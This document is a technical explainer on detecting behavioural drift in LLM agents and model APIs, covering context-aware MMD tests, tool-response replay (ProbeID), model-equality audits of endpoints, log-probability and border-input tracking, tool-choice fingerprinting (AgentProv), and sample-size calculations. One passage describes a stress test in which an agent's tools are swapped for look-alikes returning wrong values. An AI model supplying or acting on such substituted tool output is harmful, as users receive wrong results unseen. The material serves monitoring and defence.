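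The average can also hide a real change. If a fault cut Monday's refund share from 11% to 5%, Monday would match the 5% weekly average. Comparing whole weeks to each other removes the false alarms, but it delays the result and dilutes the effect of a fault that occurs only on Mondays.

Comparing Mondays with earlier Mondays solves both problems, but the reference must then cover more weeks, because each weekday has only about a seventh of the records. Yearly patterns are even harder to handle this way, because the only earlier December may be a year old, and the agent probably ran on a different model then.

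#### Context-aware drift detection

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives a general method for such comparisons. Its example is a system that recognizes animals in photographs. A batch of night photographs may contain only wolves and owls, though the full reference also includes daytime animals. The operator doesn't want an alarm every night, but does want one if owls start to appear by day. Cobb and Van Looveren warn against the common remedy of making the test less sensitive, because this also hides the changes that matter.

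Their test works as follows:

1. Attach a context to each record, such as the hour or the type of request.
2. Set aside some of the contexts in the current window, for example a quarter of them.
3. For each of these, compute an MMD² that gives most weight to records with similar contexts.
4. Average the results to get the test statistic.
5. Train a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, how likely a record is to come from the current window.
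6. Draw new "reference" and "current" labels with these probabilities, recompute the statistic, and repeat many times to get a p-value.

The last two steps replace ordinary shuffling, which would assign Tuesday records to the current window even if the real window contained only Monday records. The p-value is approximate because it relies on the classifier's estimates.

If there are only a few contexts, a team can use a simpler version:

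MMD² given context = Σ (share of current records in context c) × (MMD² within context c)

Here the permutation test shuffles labels only among records with the same context. This keeps the false-alarm guarantee if the records within each context are exchangeable.

Matching by type of request separates the two earlier explanations for the rise in refunds from 5% to 15%:

| | MMD² on all calls | MMD² given the type of request |
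|---|---|---|
| Only the users change | 0.02 | 0 |
| Only the agent changes | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Cobb and Van Looveren tested their method on photographs and simulated numbers, but not on text or agent logs. When they slightly narrowed the range of contexts in the current window, ordinary two-sample tests became badly miscalibrated, while the context-aware test remained accurate. They also tried running an ordinary MMD test on a subset of the reference with matching contexts. This was nearly as accurate in the simplest simulation but had less power, because it still compared records from different contexts.

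In the photograph experiment, the context was a model's prediction of which of six categories each image belonged to. The subset method no longer gave accurate p-values. The context-aware test had more power than ordinary MMD when only one or two categories had drifted, and about the same power when three or more had.

The method requires every context in the current window to also occur in the reference. It can't test for drift on the first day of a new promotion, because the reference contains nothing comparable. By design, it also doesn't detect changes in the contexts themselves, so a surge of fraudulent refund requests would raise no alarm if the agent handled each one as usual. The team therefore needs a separate test for changes in the mix of requests.

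A badly chosen context can hide drift too. If the agent decides which requests count as refund requests, a change in the agent can alter both the labels and the tool calls. The team should take the context from something the agent can't affect, such as the time or the customer's menu choice.

### Planned changes

After a planned change, such as a new model or prompt, an alarm against the old reference is expected. It is more useful to find out which behaviour changed and whether the team accepts it. A before-and-after comparison isn't enough to determine this, because the users may also have changed.

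It is better to send a random half of the requests to the new version and the other half to the old one during the same week. Both versions then get the same mix of users on the same days, so a difference beyond chance comes from the version. If the team approves the new version, its records can become the new reference. The log must record which version handled each request, or the new reference will mix records from both.

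An agent's memory makes this harder, because two versions that write to the same store of notes can influence each other's behaviour. The team should assign each customer to only one version and keep the versions' notes separate.

A new tool also changes the shares of the old ones. Suppose a tool for sending replacement items takes 10% of the support agent's calls, replacing the same fraction of calls to each old tool. The old shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% become 45%, 27%, 13.5% and 4.5%. Dividing these by 90% recovers the original shares, so the agent's choices among the old tools haven't changed.

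If the new tool instead takes 4 percentage points from refunds alone, refunds fall from 5% to about 1% of the calls to the old tools. The developers may have wanted this, but the test can't determine whether they did. Until the new tool has its own reference, the team can limit its use with fixed rules, such as requiring approval for expensive items.

### What to store with a reference

A stored sample is hard to interpret if nobody knows which system produced it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logging the version of the document index, approvals for changes to the prompt or the model's sampling settings, and version changes at the model's host. For an agent, a fuller record would include:

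- the model name that the program requested and the one that the provider returned
- the prompt, the sampling settings and the version of the surrounding program
- the full list of tools, with their descriptions, versions and the software libraries they depend on
- the versions of the document index and the agent's memory
- the dates, the context of each record and the rule for choosing records
- the embedding model, the kernel and the bandwidth
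- the person who approved the reference and the conditions under which it expires

If the reference and current records are chosen by different rules, the two samples can differ even when the agent hasn't changed. Pullu and colleagues sampled the reference and current data from Trendyol differently, and some columns that behaved like identification numbers pushed the KS statistic to its maximum. As a result, the test reported drift in every case, whether or not there was any. An agent team could make a similar mistake by storing only completed tasks in the reference but including unfinished ones in the current window.

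Keeping the raw text, where privacy rules allow it, lets the team re-embed both samples with a new embedding model. If the team keeps only the old vectors, it must keep using the old embedding model or collect a new reference.

### ProbeID: replaying tool calls for 77 days

A record of versions doesn't guarantee that the tools still behave the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked this by storing the responses of 59 tools on 16 MCP servers and repeating the same calls over 77 days. The tools were publicly available, only read data and needed no access key.

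The researchers ran each call three times at the start to measure how much its response normally varied. They repeated the calls after 1 day, after 22 days and on nine later dates. Before comparing responses, they removed details such as timestamps and request numbers. They scored differences from 0 (identical) to 1 (the largest possible difference), and counted a tool as having drifted if its responses changed by more than they had varied at the start.

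Seven of the 59 tools drifted. The clearest gradual change was in a tool that recommends pages from the documentation of Amazon Web Services (AWS):

| Days since the reference | 1 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 34 | 41 | 48 | 55 | 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The tool's recorded version stayed the same throughout, and two other tools on the same server didn't change. Chen and colleagues attribute the drift to the documentation service behind the tool but couldn't identify the exact cause. They measured every distance from the original reference, so the results don't show how much a sliding reference would have missed.

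Three of the other drifting tools report the weather, so their answers should change. When the researchers reinstalled the last three at the same version numbers, the installer chose a different version of a library that the tools depend on, which changed the wording of their error messages. None of the seven changes appears to be malicious.

The raw count at the end was ten, but the researchers excluded three tools whose results came from their own test setup. One of these changed because someone had renamed a folder on the test computer. With a frozen reference, the monitoring setup has to stay the same too.

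The sample is small and leaves out tools that need a login or change data, so seven out of 59 isn't an estimate of how often tools drift in general. Some of the stable results are uninformative because ten tools returned only errors. The study measures what tools return, not which tools an agent chooses, though a changed response can affect an agent's next step.

Chen and colleagues ran an automatic check on the final replay, using at most 32 stored calls per tool and a threshold that allowed for chance. It flagged only three of the seven tools. Of the four it missed, three had just one stored call each, and the fourth varied too much from the start.

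The best way to compare responses depended on how much a tool's responses varied. For tools that always give the same answer, checking whether the responses were equal required the fewest calls. MMD worked better with heavy random noise added to the values.

The researchers also tested whether such checks protect an agent. They gave an agent 16 tasks and replaced some of its tools with versions that had the same names and descriptions but returned wrong values. Without checks, the agent received at least one wrong value in 15 tasks. Comparing each tool's responses with its stored ones reduced this to nine. The benchmark's task success score was perfect with and without the wrong values, so a team watching only that score would not have noticed the problem.

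The remaining wrong values came from two tools whose stored calls did not trigger the changed behaviour. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent has saved. Its stored calls referred to matrices that had not been saved, so the original and altered tools returned the same error. More calls of this kind would not have exposed the difference. The reference had to include a call that first saved a matrix and then computed its determinant.

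## Testing the model with fixed prompts

ProbeID checks an agent's tools by replaying stored calls. A team can check the model similarly by sending it the same prompts at regular intervals and comparing the new answers with stored ones. Because the team chooses the prompts, a change in users can't cause a difference in the answers. In the earlier formula, P(request) stays constant, so only P(tool | request) can change.

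One answer per prompt isn't enough, because language models usually pick each token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the program draws each token with the probability the model assigns it. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely one.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make answers repeatable in practice. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts at this setting to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same two models. The services' outputs never exactly matched the local copies' outputs. One reason is that a server processes many users' requests together, and the batch size can affect rounding in the calculations. A team therefore has to send each prompt several times and compare two samples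 of answers.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed MMD for this comparison, and their test is the baseline for most later methods. They wanted to know whether companies that sell access to a model run the model they advertise. A company can save memory by storing the model's weights at lower precision (quantization), which slightly changes the outputs. It can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The reference sample comes either from a trusted copy of the model or, for detecting drift, from the same service at an earlier date.

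Their kernel gives two answers to different prompts a score of 0. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two strings have the same token. It is named after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which they differ. If each word is one token, "Your parcel will arrive on Monday" and "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" score 5. If the second answer is "Hello, your parcel will arrive on Monday", every word moves along by one position and the score is 0. A small change at the start of an answer can therefore have a large effect on the test.

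The kernel's feature vector has one entry for each combination of position and token. For a single prompt, we therefore get MMD² by computing the sum of squared differences in shares, as we did for tool names, at each token position and adding the results. If all prompts are equally common, the overall MMD² is proportional to the average of the single-prompt values.

This also means that the Hamming kernel can miss changes in which words occur together. Suppose that half of a model's answers are "refund approved" and half are "exchange denied", and that it switches to "refund denied" and "exchange approved" in equal shares. Each position still has the same shares of words, so MMD is zero. A kernel that scores 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise would detect the switch if the samples were large enough. But answers of 50 tokens rarely repeat, so in a small sample nearly all of that kernel's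 values would be 0. Gao and colleagues chose the Hamming kernel because it needs fewer samples, even though it isn't characteristic.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" evaluated a maximum mean discrepancy test with 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia in one of five languages. Each version of a model gave ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt, at temperature 1. The altered versions used weights at 4, 8 or 16 bits instead of full precision, or had a watermark. At a significance threshold of 0.05, the test's median power across these changes was 77.4%. It had much less power against the 16-bit versions, which differ least from the original.

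The test could also detect further training. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code. After a single pass through the data, the test's power exceeded 50%, even though the test prompts were unrelated to code. Replacing the model was easier to detect. Among 13 models, the power was 100% for every pair except some within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

#### The audit of 31 services

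In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, which are addresses where a company offers a particular model. The endpoints belonged to nine companies and served four versions of Llama, whose weights are public. Storing a model in 16 bits is harmless, so the researchers accepted an endpoint if it matched either the full-precision or the 16-bit version. They ran each test ten times at a threshold of 0.01 and flagged the endpoint if at least half of the runs rejected. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than $1.

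Some differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo. For one prompt about a book, three sample answers from Perplexity named the same publisher and year, while the published model's answers varied. Perplexity may have been using a less random setting than the researchers requested.

The result also depended on the prompts. Several endpoints passed with the Wikipedia passages but failed with coding tasks or general instructions. A team should therefore include prompts that resemble its agent's work.

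The audit describes services as they were two years ago. A flag doesn't show what the company changed or whether the answers got worse. On the coding tasks, the difference in accuracy between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in MMD. Two versions that both fail a task can still have a large MMD between them if they fail in different ways.

#### Weak results with quantized models

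Cai and colleagues ran the same kind of test with the Hamming kernel, Wikipedia prompts and 50-token answers, and got much worse results. When they compared smaller models with quantized versions, the power was always below 20% and usually close to 5%, which is about the power of a test that raises alarms at random 5% of the time.

It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. The median power of 77.4% includes watermarks and 4-bit weights, which should be easier to detect than 8-bit weights, but Gao and colleagues also report good power against 8-bit weights. Cai and colleagues got their p-values by shuffling, while Gao and colleagues drew extra reference samples for their main results. Shuffling can have less power, though Gao and colleagues found the same trends with both methods. A team shouldn't expect 77% power for its own model without first trying the test on a known change.

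Other methods did no better at recognizing quantized models. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training examples per version. Accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%. The same type of classifier had reached about 98% in earlier work that compared entirely different models.

Failing to detect that a model has been quantized is sometimes harmless. Llama-3 70B answered 78.2% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly at full precision and 77.8% with 8-bit weights. But on a set of mathematics problems, the smaller Llama-3 8B scored 20.4% at full precision and only 15.2% with 8-bit weights.

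Cai and colleagues warn that the opposite error is also possible, because two honest copies of the same model can have a large MMD if they run on different software. They give Together AI as an example of a reputable service where this happens, although all of its endpoints had passed the earlier audit. (Liang is a co-founder of the company, which the paper discloses.) For drift detection, a team can avoid most of this problem by taking its reference sample from the service it monitors. New hardware or software can still cause an alarm, but a permanent difference between two companies' systems can't.

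### Stability Monitor

Gao and colleagues designed their test for occasional audits. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, present a system called Stability Monitor that repeats such a test every few hours. Each round takes 800 requests with answers of only a few tokens. The system works as follows:

1. Send each prompt in a fixed set many times and embed the answers.
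2. For each prompt, compute the energy distance between the new answers and the stored ones.
3. Add up the distances over all prompts.
4. Shuffle the labels within each prompt to get a p-value for the sum.
5. Combine the p-values of successive rounds into a running measure of evidence (an e-value), and report a change when it passes a threshold.
6. After a change, make the latest round the new reference.

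To test the system, Leshin and colleagues ran a model on their own server, collected a round every hour and then made one change. They tried five kinds of change:

| Change | Example | Rounds until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Different model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| New version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Different software for running the model | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantization | Qwen2.5-14B from 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
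| Lower temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The system took about 18 hours to detect the temperature change because no single round gave strong enough evidence, so it had to combine many. Leshin and colleagues' immediate detection of 8-bit weights contrasts with the results of Cai and colleagues, but Leshin and colleagues used different models, more requests and embeddings instead of the Hamming kernel. They report no false alarms, but they don't say how often they repeated each change or how long they watched an unchanged model, so the experiments don't give reliable estimates of power or the false-alarm rate.

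The researchers also followed one model, Kimi-K2, at several companies. In November 2025, the system detected no changes at the endpoint of Moonshot, which created the model. At DeepInfra, it detected a change in nearly every round, even though it replaced the reference each time.

DeepInfra probably wasn't replacing the model every few hours. A company can spread requests over machines with different hardware and software, and the mix may vary from hour to hour. The answers in one round then share conditions that the next round doesn't have. Shuffling single answers ignores this, just as shuffling single tool calls ignores that they come from the same conversation. To avoid such alarms, a team could collect several reference rounds over a week and shuffle whole rounds. The test would then take longer to detect real changes, because it would need several current rounds too.

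An alarm can also be correct even when the model has not changed. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint at a company called Parasail, and its staff confirmed that they had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

### Tests that need only one token

Sending hundreds of requests every few hours becomes expensive if a team monitors many endpoints. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduces the cost by using token probabilities instead of the text of the answer. Some services return the logarithm of the probability the model gave each of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so one request yields several precise numbers instead of a single random token.

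One method sends the prompt "x" and requests a single token in reply. For each token, it averages the log-probability over the reference sample and over the current one, then takes the absolute difference. The test statistic is the average of these differences, and a permutation test gives the p-value. The method needs repeated requests because the log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed.

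To compare methods, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five models by training them further, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise to them. Some of the changes were as small as a single training step. The table compares log-probability tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a test on accuracy in 100 algebra questions. ROC AUC here measures how well each method tells changed models from unchanged ones:

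| Method | ROC AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices. All three methods had trouble detecting low-rank fine-tuning, which alters the weights much less than ordinary training.

The low cost let the researchers monitor 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 answers with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on models with public weights and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Because the method compared each day only with the day before, it could have missed slow changes.

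No company confirmed any of the 37 changes, and not all of them were necessarily model replacements. When the researchers asked about some early cases, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly. In one case, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the service converts between text and tokens.

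The main limitation is that most services don't provide log-probabilities. In the study, only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a website that gives access to many companies' models, provided them.

#### Border inputs

B3IT, a later method by some of the same researchers, needs only the text of the answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, small fluctuations in the calculations determine which of the two appears. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time. Most prompts are useless for this purpose because one token is clearly the most likely and remains so after a small change.

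B3IT works in two stages:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that get different answers. Send five of these another 50 times each as a reference.
2. At every later check, send each of the five prompts three times and compare the shares of the answers with the reference.

If all five prompts were exactly tied, an unchanged model would have a (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%, chance of giving three identical answers to each prompt. If a change to the model breaks all five ties, it will always give three identical answers to each, so 15 tokens can be enough to detect the change.

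On nine altered models, B3IT reached a ROC AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. B3IT found suitable prompts for 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on the search budget. The prompts rarely work for other models, so a team has to search again after each change of model.

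The researchers also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The notice is better evidence than the earlier study had, but it confirms only one of the eight changes.

A team monitoring an agent may not want such sensitivity. A single training step or a new graphics card can change which of two tied tokens appears, but it is unlikely to affect whether a support agent issues a refund. A one-token reply to a meaningless prompt also gives the team no information about which tools the agent will choose.

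### Why models prefer certain tools

A more relevant approach is to give the model a task that several tools can do equally well. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows that models don't choose among such tools at random. If they did, their choices would all look the same. The researchers built ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

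They measured bias as the share of choices that would have to move to another tool to make all five equally common. The next table gives this share for the tools themselves and for their positions in the list:

| Model | Bias towards certain tools | Bias towards certain positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 42% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33% | 17% |
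| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 25% | 50% |

When no tool was a clear favourite, models relied more on position. The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the request, and scrambling descriptions shifted the choices. Training can also create a preference. After further training on about 3.5 million tokens of text full of references to one tool, Qwen3-8B chose that tool more often. None of these factors fully explains the preferences.

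Models trained on different data can thus choose different tools, and a new version of a model may differ from the old one. But often they differ only in how strongly they prefer a tool. Blankenstein and colleagues found that the five models in the table tended to favour the same tools, so a test needs enough samples to distinguish, say, a 60% preference from an 80% one. These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may have other preferences.

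### AgentProv: MMD on tool choices

AgentProv, an auditing method by Wang and colleagues, uses a model's preferences among equivalent tools to check which model a service runs. It is the most direct published use of MMD on tool choices. Its standard version has 20 tasks, each with several tools that do the same thing. In one task, the user asks for a team meeting on Thursday at 2 pm, and the model can call create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event or book_calendar_event. In another, it can send a greeting through Gmail, Outlook or a generic mail server.

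To try to rule out other reasons for a choice, the researchers put the tools in a new random order for every request, gave them descriptions of similar length and structure, and worded the requests to avoid hinting at any tool. Answering without a tool or making a call with faulty syntax counts as a separate outcome.

The test consists of five steps:

1. Send each of the 20 tasks 50 times to the reference model and 50 times to the service, at temperature 0.7.
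2. Record which tool the model calls each time.
3. Compute MMD² with a kernel that scores 1 if two calls have the same task and the same tool, and 0 otherwise.
4. Within each task, pool the 100 calls and randomly divide them into two groups of 50. Recompute MMD² over all the tasks, and repeat this 1,000 times.
5. Report a difference if the original MMD² exceeds 95% of the shuffled values.

Suppose the reference model chooses create_event in 40 of 50 runs and schedule_meeting in the other 10, while the service chooses each 25 times. The squared differences for this task add up to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, about ten times the average that chance alone would produce. Since each task makes up a twentieth of all calls, this task adds 0.18/20², or 0.00045, to the overall MMD². These contributions also show which tasks caused an alarm.

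Shuffling within tasks keeps 50 calls per task on each side. If the program shuffled all 2,000 calls together, some tasks would have more calls on one side. That imbalance can't happen in the real comparison, so it would inflate the shuffled values and make the test less powerful.

#### Telling models apart

Wang and colleagues compared 36 models with public weights and 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. AgentProv separated all 630 pairs and never rejected a model when comparing it with itself. It also separated nine OpenAI models from each other, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Model Equality Testing did equally well on the 36 models, so comparing tool choices has no advantage over comparing text when only the model changes.

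The next table shows how often AgentProv separated two different models with fewer tasks or fewer runs of each task:

| Tasks | 5 runs each | 10 runs each | 25 runs each | 50 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.7% | 66.7% | 92.7% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 60.5% | 91.9% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 65.6% | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 40 | 64.8% | 95.7% | 100% | 100% |

Running each task more times helps more than adding new tasks. With 200 requests per model, 40 tasks run 5 times each separate 65% of the pairs, while 20 tasks run 10 times each separate 94%. Ten tasks run 25 times each take 250 requests and separate 99%. The full version takes 1,000 requests and costs less than $1 at typical prices. These percentages are for pairs of different models, and a minor update to one model could be much harder to detect.

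The test also raised fewer false alarms than its 5% threshold allows. The researchers compared each of the 36 models with itself for 24 combinations of tasks and runs. Only 1 of these 864 comparisons led to a rejection, while the threshold would allow about 43. This may be because some models choose the same tool almost every time, which produces many ties.

The distances between models reflect how they were trained. In seven of eight model families, members were closer to each other than to other models. The exception was Hermes, whose developer took three unrelated models and trained them further on the same kind of data. Each Hermes model was closer to the model it came from than to the other Hermes models, so this training had changed tool preferences only a little. By contrast, a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason before answering was about 14 times as far from the other Qwen3 models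 as they were from each other. A provider's update could have a small or large effect on tool choices, depending on the type of training.

#### Added system prompts

AgentProv's main advantage appears when a provider adds its own instructions before the user's request. Wang and colleagues took five small models, left their weights unchanged and added one of three system prompts: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", or a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens. They compared each model with its original behaviour. RUT, another text test, ranks each answer among the reference model's own answers.

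| Added prompt | Model Equality Testing | RUT | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 rejected | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| One short sentence | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service instruction | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

AgentProv's one rejection involved Gemma-3-1B, which began to format its tool calls differently under the longest prompt.

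The text tests gave false positives for model replacement, but they probably detected a real change in the distribution of answers. A team that parses its agent's text might want to know about such a change, while one that cares only about tool calls would prefer AgentProv.

AgentProv is less robust to prompts like those real agents have. When the prompts included instructions from an agent framework, which asked for one well-formed call from a fixed list of tools, AgentProv rejected two of six unchanged models and Model Equality Testing rejected four. Some edits to an agent's instructions are therefore likely to change its tool choices.

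AgentProv can also miss changes that text tests detect. When two models were run with 4-bit weights, the text tests rejected both, but AgentProv rejected only one. With 8-bit weights, neither AgentProv nor the text tests rejected either model.

#### Commercial services

Wang and colleagues also tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter against local copies of the same models. AgentProv accepted seven, RUT two, and Model Equality Testing one. To look for hidden instructions, the researchers compared each endpoint's reported prompt token count with their own. Five endpoints reported extra tokens. Model Equality Testing rejected all five, while AgentProv rejected only the one with the most extra tokens, 25.

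This fits the idea that text tests react to hidden instructions and AgentProv mostly doesn't. But nobody outside the companies knows which models the endpoints were running. If some companies had quantized their models, some of AgentProv's seven acceptances could be changes it failed to detect.

### From the model to the agent

The fixed prompts in all these studies test a model or the service that runs it, not an agent's real work. Even for a model service, the cause of an alarm can be unclear. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Their test needs five such prompts and 250 requests, and costs less than 5 cents. They point out that it can't distinguish a different model from other changes in the service, such as an added tool or document search.

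For the support agent, a test with prompts about meetings and greetings could show that the provider had changed the model, but not whether the agent had begun to issue more refunds. The team can get closer to answering that question by running AgentProv's procedure on the whole agent, including its instructions and tools. The prompts could be typical customer requests without personal details. To keep the test from paying out money, the team would have to replace the refund tool with an imitation that always returns the same result.

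Such a test can separate the two explanations for the rise in refunds from 5% to 15%. If only the users have changed, the agent treats the fixed requests as before, and the test should find no difference. If the agent has begun to call the refund tool for 10% of requests about other matters, running ten such requests 50 times each would produce about 50 refund calls instead of none. A prompt set that contained only refund requests would miss this change.

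The requests also have to reproduce the conditions under which a fault occurs. Anthropic's coding agent lost its earlier reasoning only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so requests in fresh sessions would not have triggered the bug. A fresh session also lacks the notes an agent has built up about a customer. To test how the current agent uses such notes, the team could save several copies of them and load the same copy before each run, but this would not cover what the agent has written in its notes since.

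## Sample size and what a test can detect

A team can choose how many answers to collect when it uses fixed prompts, but with logged traffic it has to wait for customers to send enough requests. In both cases, the number of records limits which changes a test can detect and determines how to interpret a given distance.

In the running example, where refunds rise from 5% to 15% of calls, the true MMD² is 0.02 regardless of sample size, but the estimate depends on how many calls the team collects. For an unchanged agent, the biased estimate averages 0.025 with 50 calls in each sample and 0.0025 with 500. An estimate of 0.025 is therefore ordinary with 50 calls per sample, but with 500 it is ten times the average for an unchanged agent.

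The chi-squared statistic has the sample size built in, so its critical value stays the same. With four tools, an unchanged agent exceeds 7.81 about 5% of the time. The power figures below are large-sample approximations for independent calls:

| Calls in each sample | Average biased MMD², no change | Average biased MMD², refunds at 15% | Chi-squared at the true shares | Power of the chi-squared test |
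|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 3.1 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 6.1 | 53% |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.027 | 12.2 | 85% |
| 500 | 0.0025 | 0.023 | 30.6 | over 99% |

With 50 calls in each sample, the team would miss a tripling of refunds about seven times out of ten.

### Smaller changes need far more data

Chance differences between the shares in two samples of n records each shrink in proportion to 1/√n. MMD² squares these differences, so without drift it shrinks like 1/n, and MMD shrinks like 1/√n. Gretton and colleagues prove that the smallest MMD the test can distinguish from zero also shrinks like 1/√n, so a team needs about four times as many records to detect an MMD half as large.

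For the support agent, with knowledge search falling by as much as refunds rise, the chi-squared test needs the following numbers of calls:

| Refund share rises from 5% to | True MMD² | Calls in each sample for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.02 | 180 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 570 |
| 7% | 0.0008 | 2,900 |
| 6% | 0.0002 | 10,800 |
| 5.1% | 0.000002 | 1,000,000 |

The choice of statistic also affects what a test can detect. With 200 calls in each sample, a permutation test on MMD² would detect the rise to 15% only about two thirds of the time, compared with 85% for chi-squared, because MMD² gives less weight to changes in uncommon tools. Gretton and colleagues note that MMD may not be the best choice for a short list of categories, and cite a result that Pearson's chi-squared is optimal for comparing a sample with known shares.

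A larger reference sample also helps, but because the noise depends on 1/m + 1/n, even an unlimited reference only halves the number of calls needed in the current window, compared with using samples of equal size.

Power figures from one study don't carry over to another setting. Model Equality Testing's median power of 77.4% and AgentProv's 100% were each measured with one sample size and one set of changes.

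### A threshold for every distribution

Gretton and colleagues' threshold that holds for every P makes the cost of ignoring the data visible. If no kernel value exceeds K and both samples have n records, the test reports drift when the biased MMD exceeds

√(2K/n) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/α)))

With K = 1, n = 100 and α = 0.05, this gives the threshold of 0.49 mentioned earlier, or 0.24 when squared. About 0.14 of the 0.49 allows for the estimator's bias, and the other 0.35 for chance variation. A permutation test on the support agent's tool names would lower the squared threshold to about 0.038. In the running example, the average estimate exceeds the permutation threshold once each sample has about 120 calls, but it exceeds the general threshold only once each has about 1,100.

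Gretton and colleagues give two reasons why their threshold is so high. It has to hold for the worst possible distribution, whereas shuffling sets a threshold from the records at hand. It also comes from inequalities that bound the estimate's error loosely, even in the worst case. For example, the allowance for bias is calculated as if two random records had a similarity of 0. In the agent's reference distribution, 36.5% of pairs are calls to the same tool and have a similarity of 1, so the actual bias is smaller.

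### Long embeddings

Text usually needs more records than tool names, because an embedding has hundreds of coordinates and most of them may have nothing to do with the drift. Suppose that the average of one coordinate moves by half a standard deviation and the others stay the same. If the coordinates are independent and equally variable, the number of texts needed in each sample for 80% power is roughly:

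- 63 for a test on that coordinate alone
- 190 for MMD with a linear kernel on 32 coordinates
- 820 for the same test on 768 coordinates

The true MMD² is 0.25 in all three cases, but each extra coordinate adds its own chance difference, so the noise in the unbiased estimate grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. A Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth would probably need similar sample sizes, since it behaves much like a linear kernel when the mean shifts. In real data the coordinates are correlated, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than 768.

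Adding dimensions reduces a test's power when the added coordinates haven't changed, but can increase it when they drift too. Gretton and colleagues report good results on data with far more dimensions than records, including a simulation in which performance improved as they added dimensions. If all 768 coordinates moved by half a standard deviation, the true MMD² would grow 768-fold and the noise only about 28-fold.

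### Fixed cut-offs for PSI

Many teams compare a distance with a fixed number instead of running a test. The best-known cut-offs are those for the population stability index (PSI). *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to a 1994 book by Lewis on credit scoring. Regardless of sample size, the rule treats a PSI below 0.10 as needing no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 as needing investigation, and anything higher as a material change.

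Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, use an earlier result by Yurdakul and Naranjo to show what this omission does. If nothing has changed and there are B categories, PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/m + 1/n). Its average is therefore

(B − 1)(1/m + 1/n)

With 10 categories and 100 items in each sample, this is 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, which counts as a moderate change under the rule. An unchanged system would exceed 0.10 about 83% of the time and 0.25 about 19% of the time.

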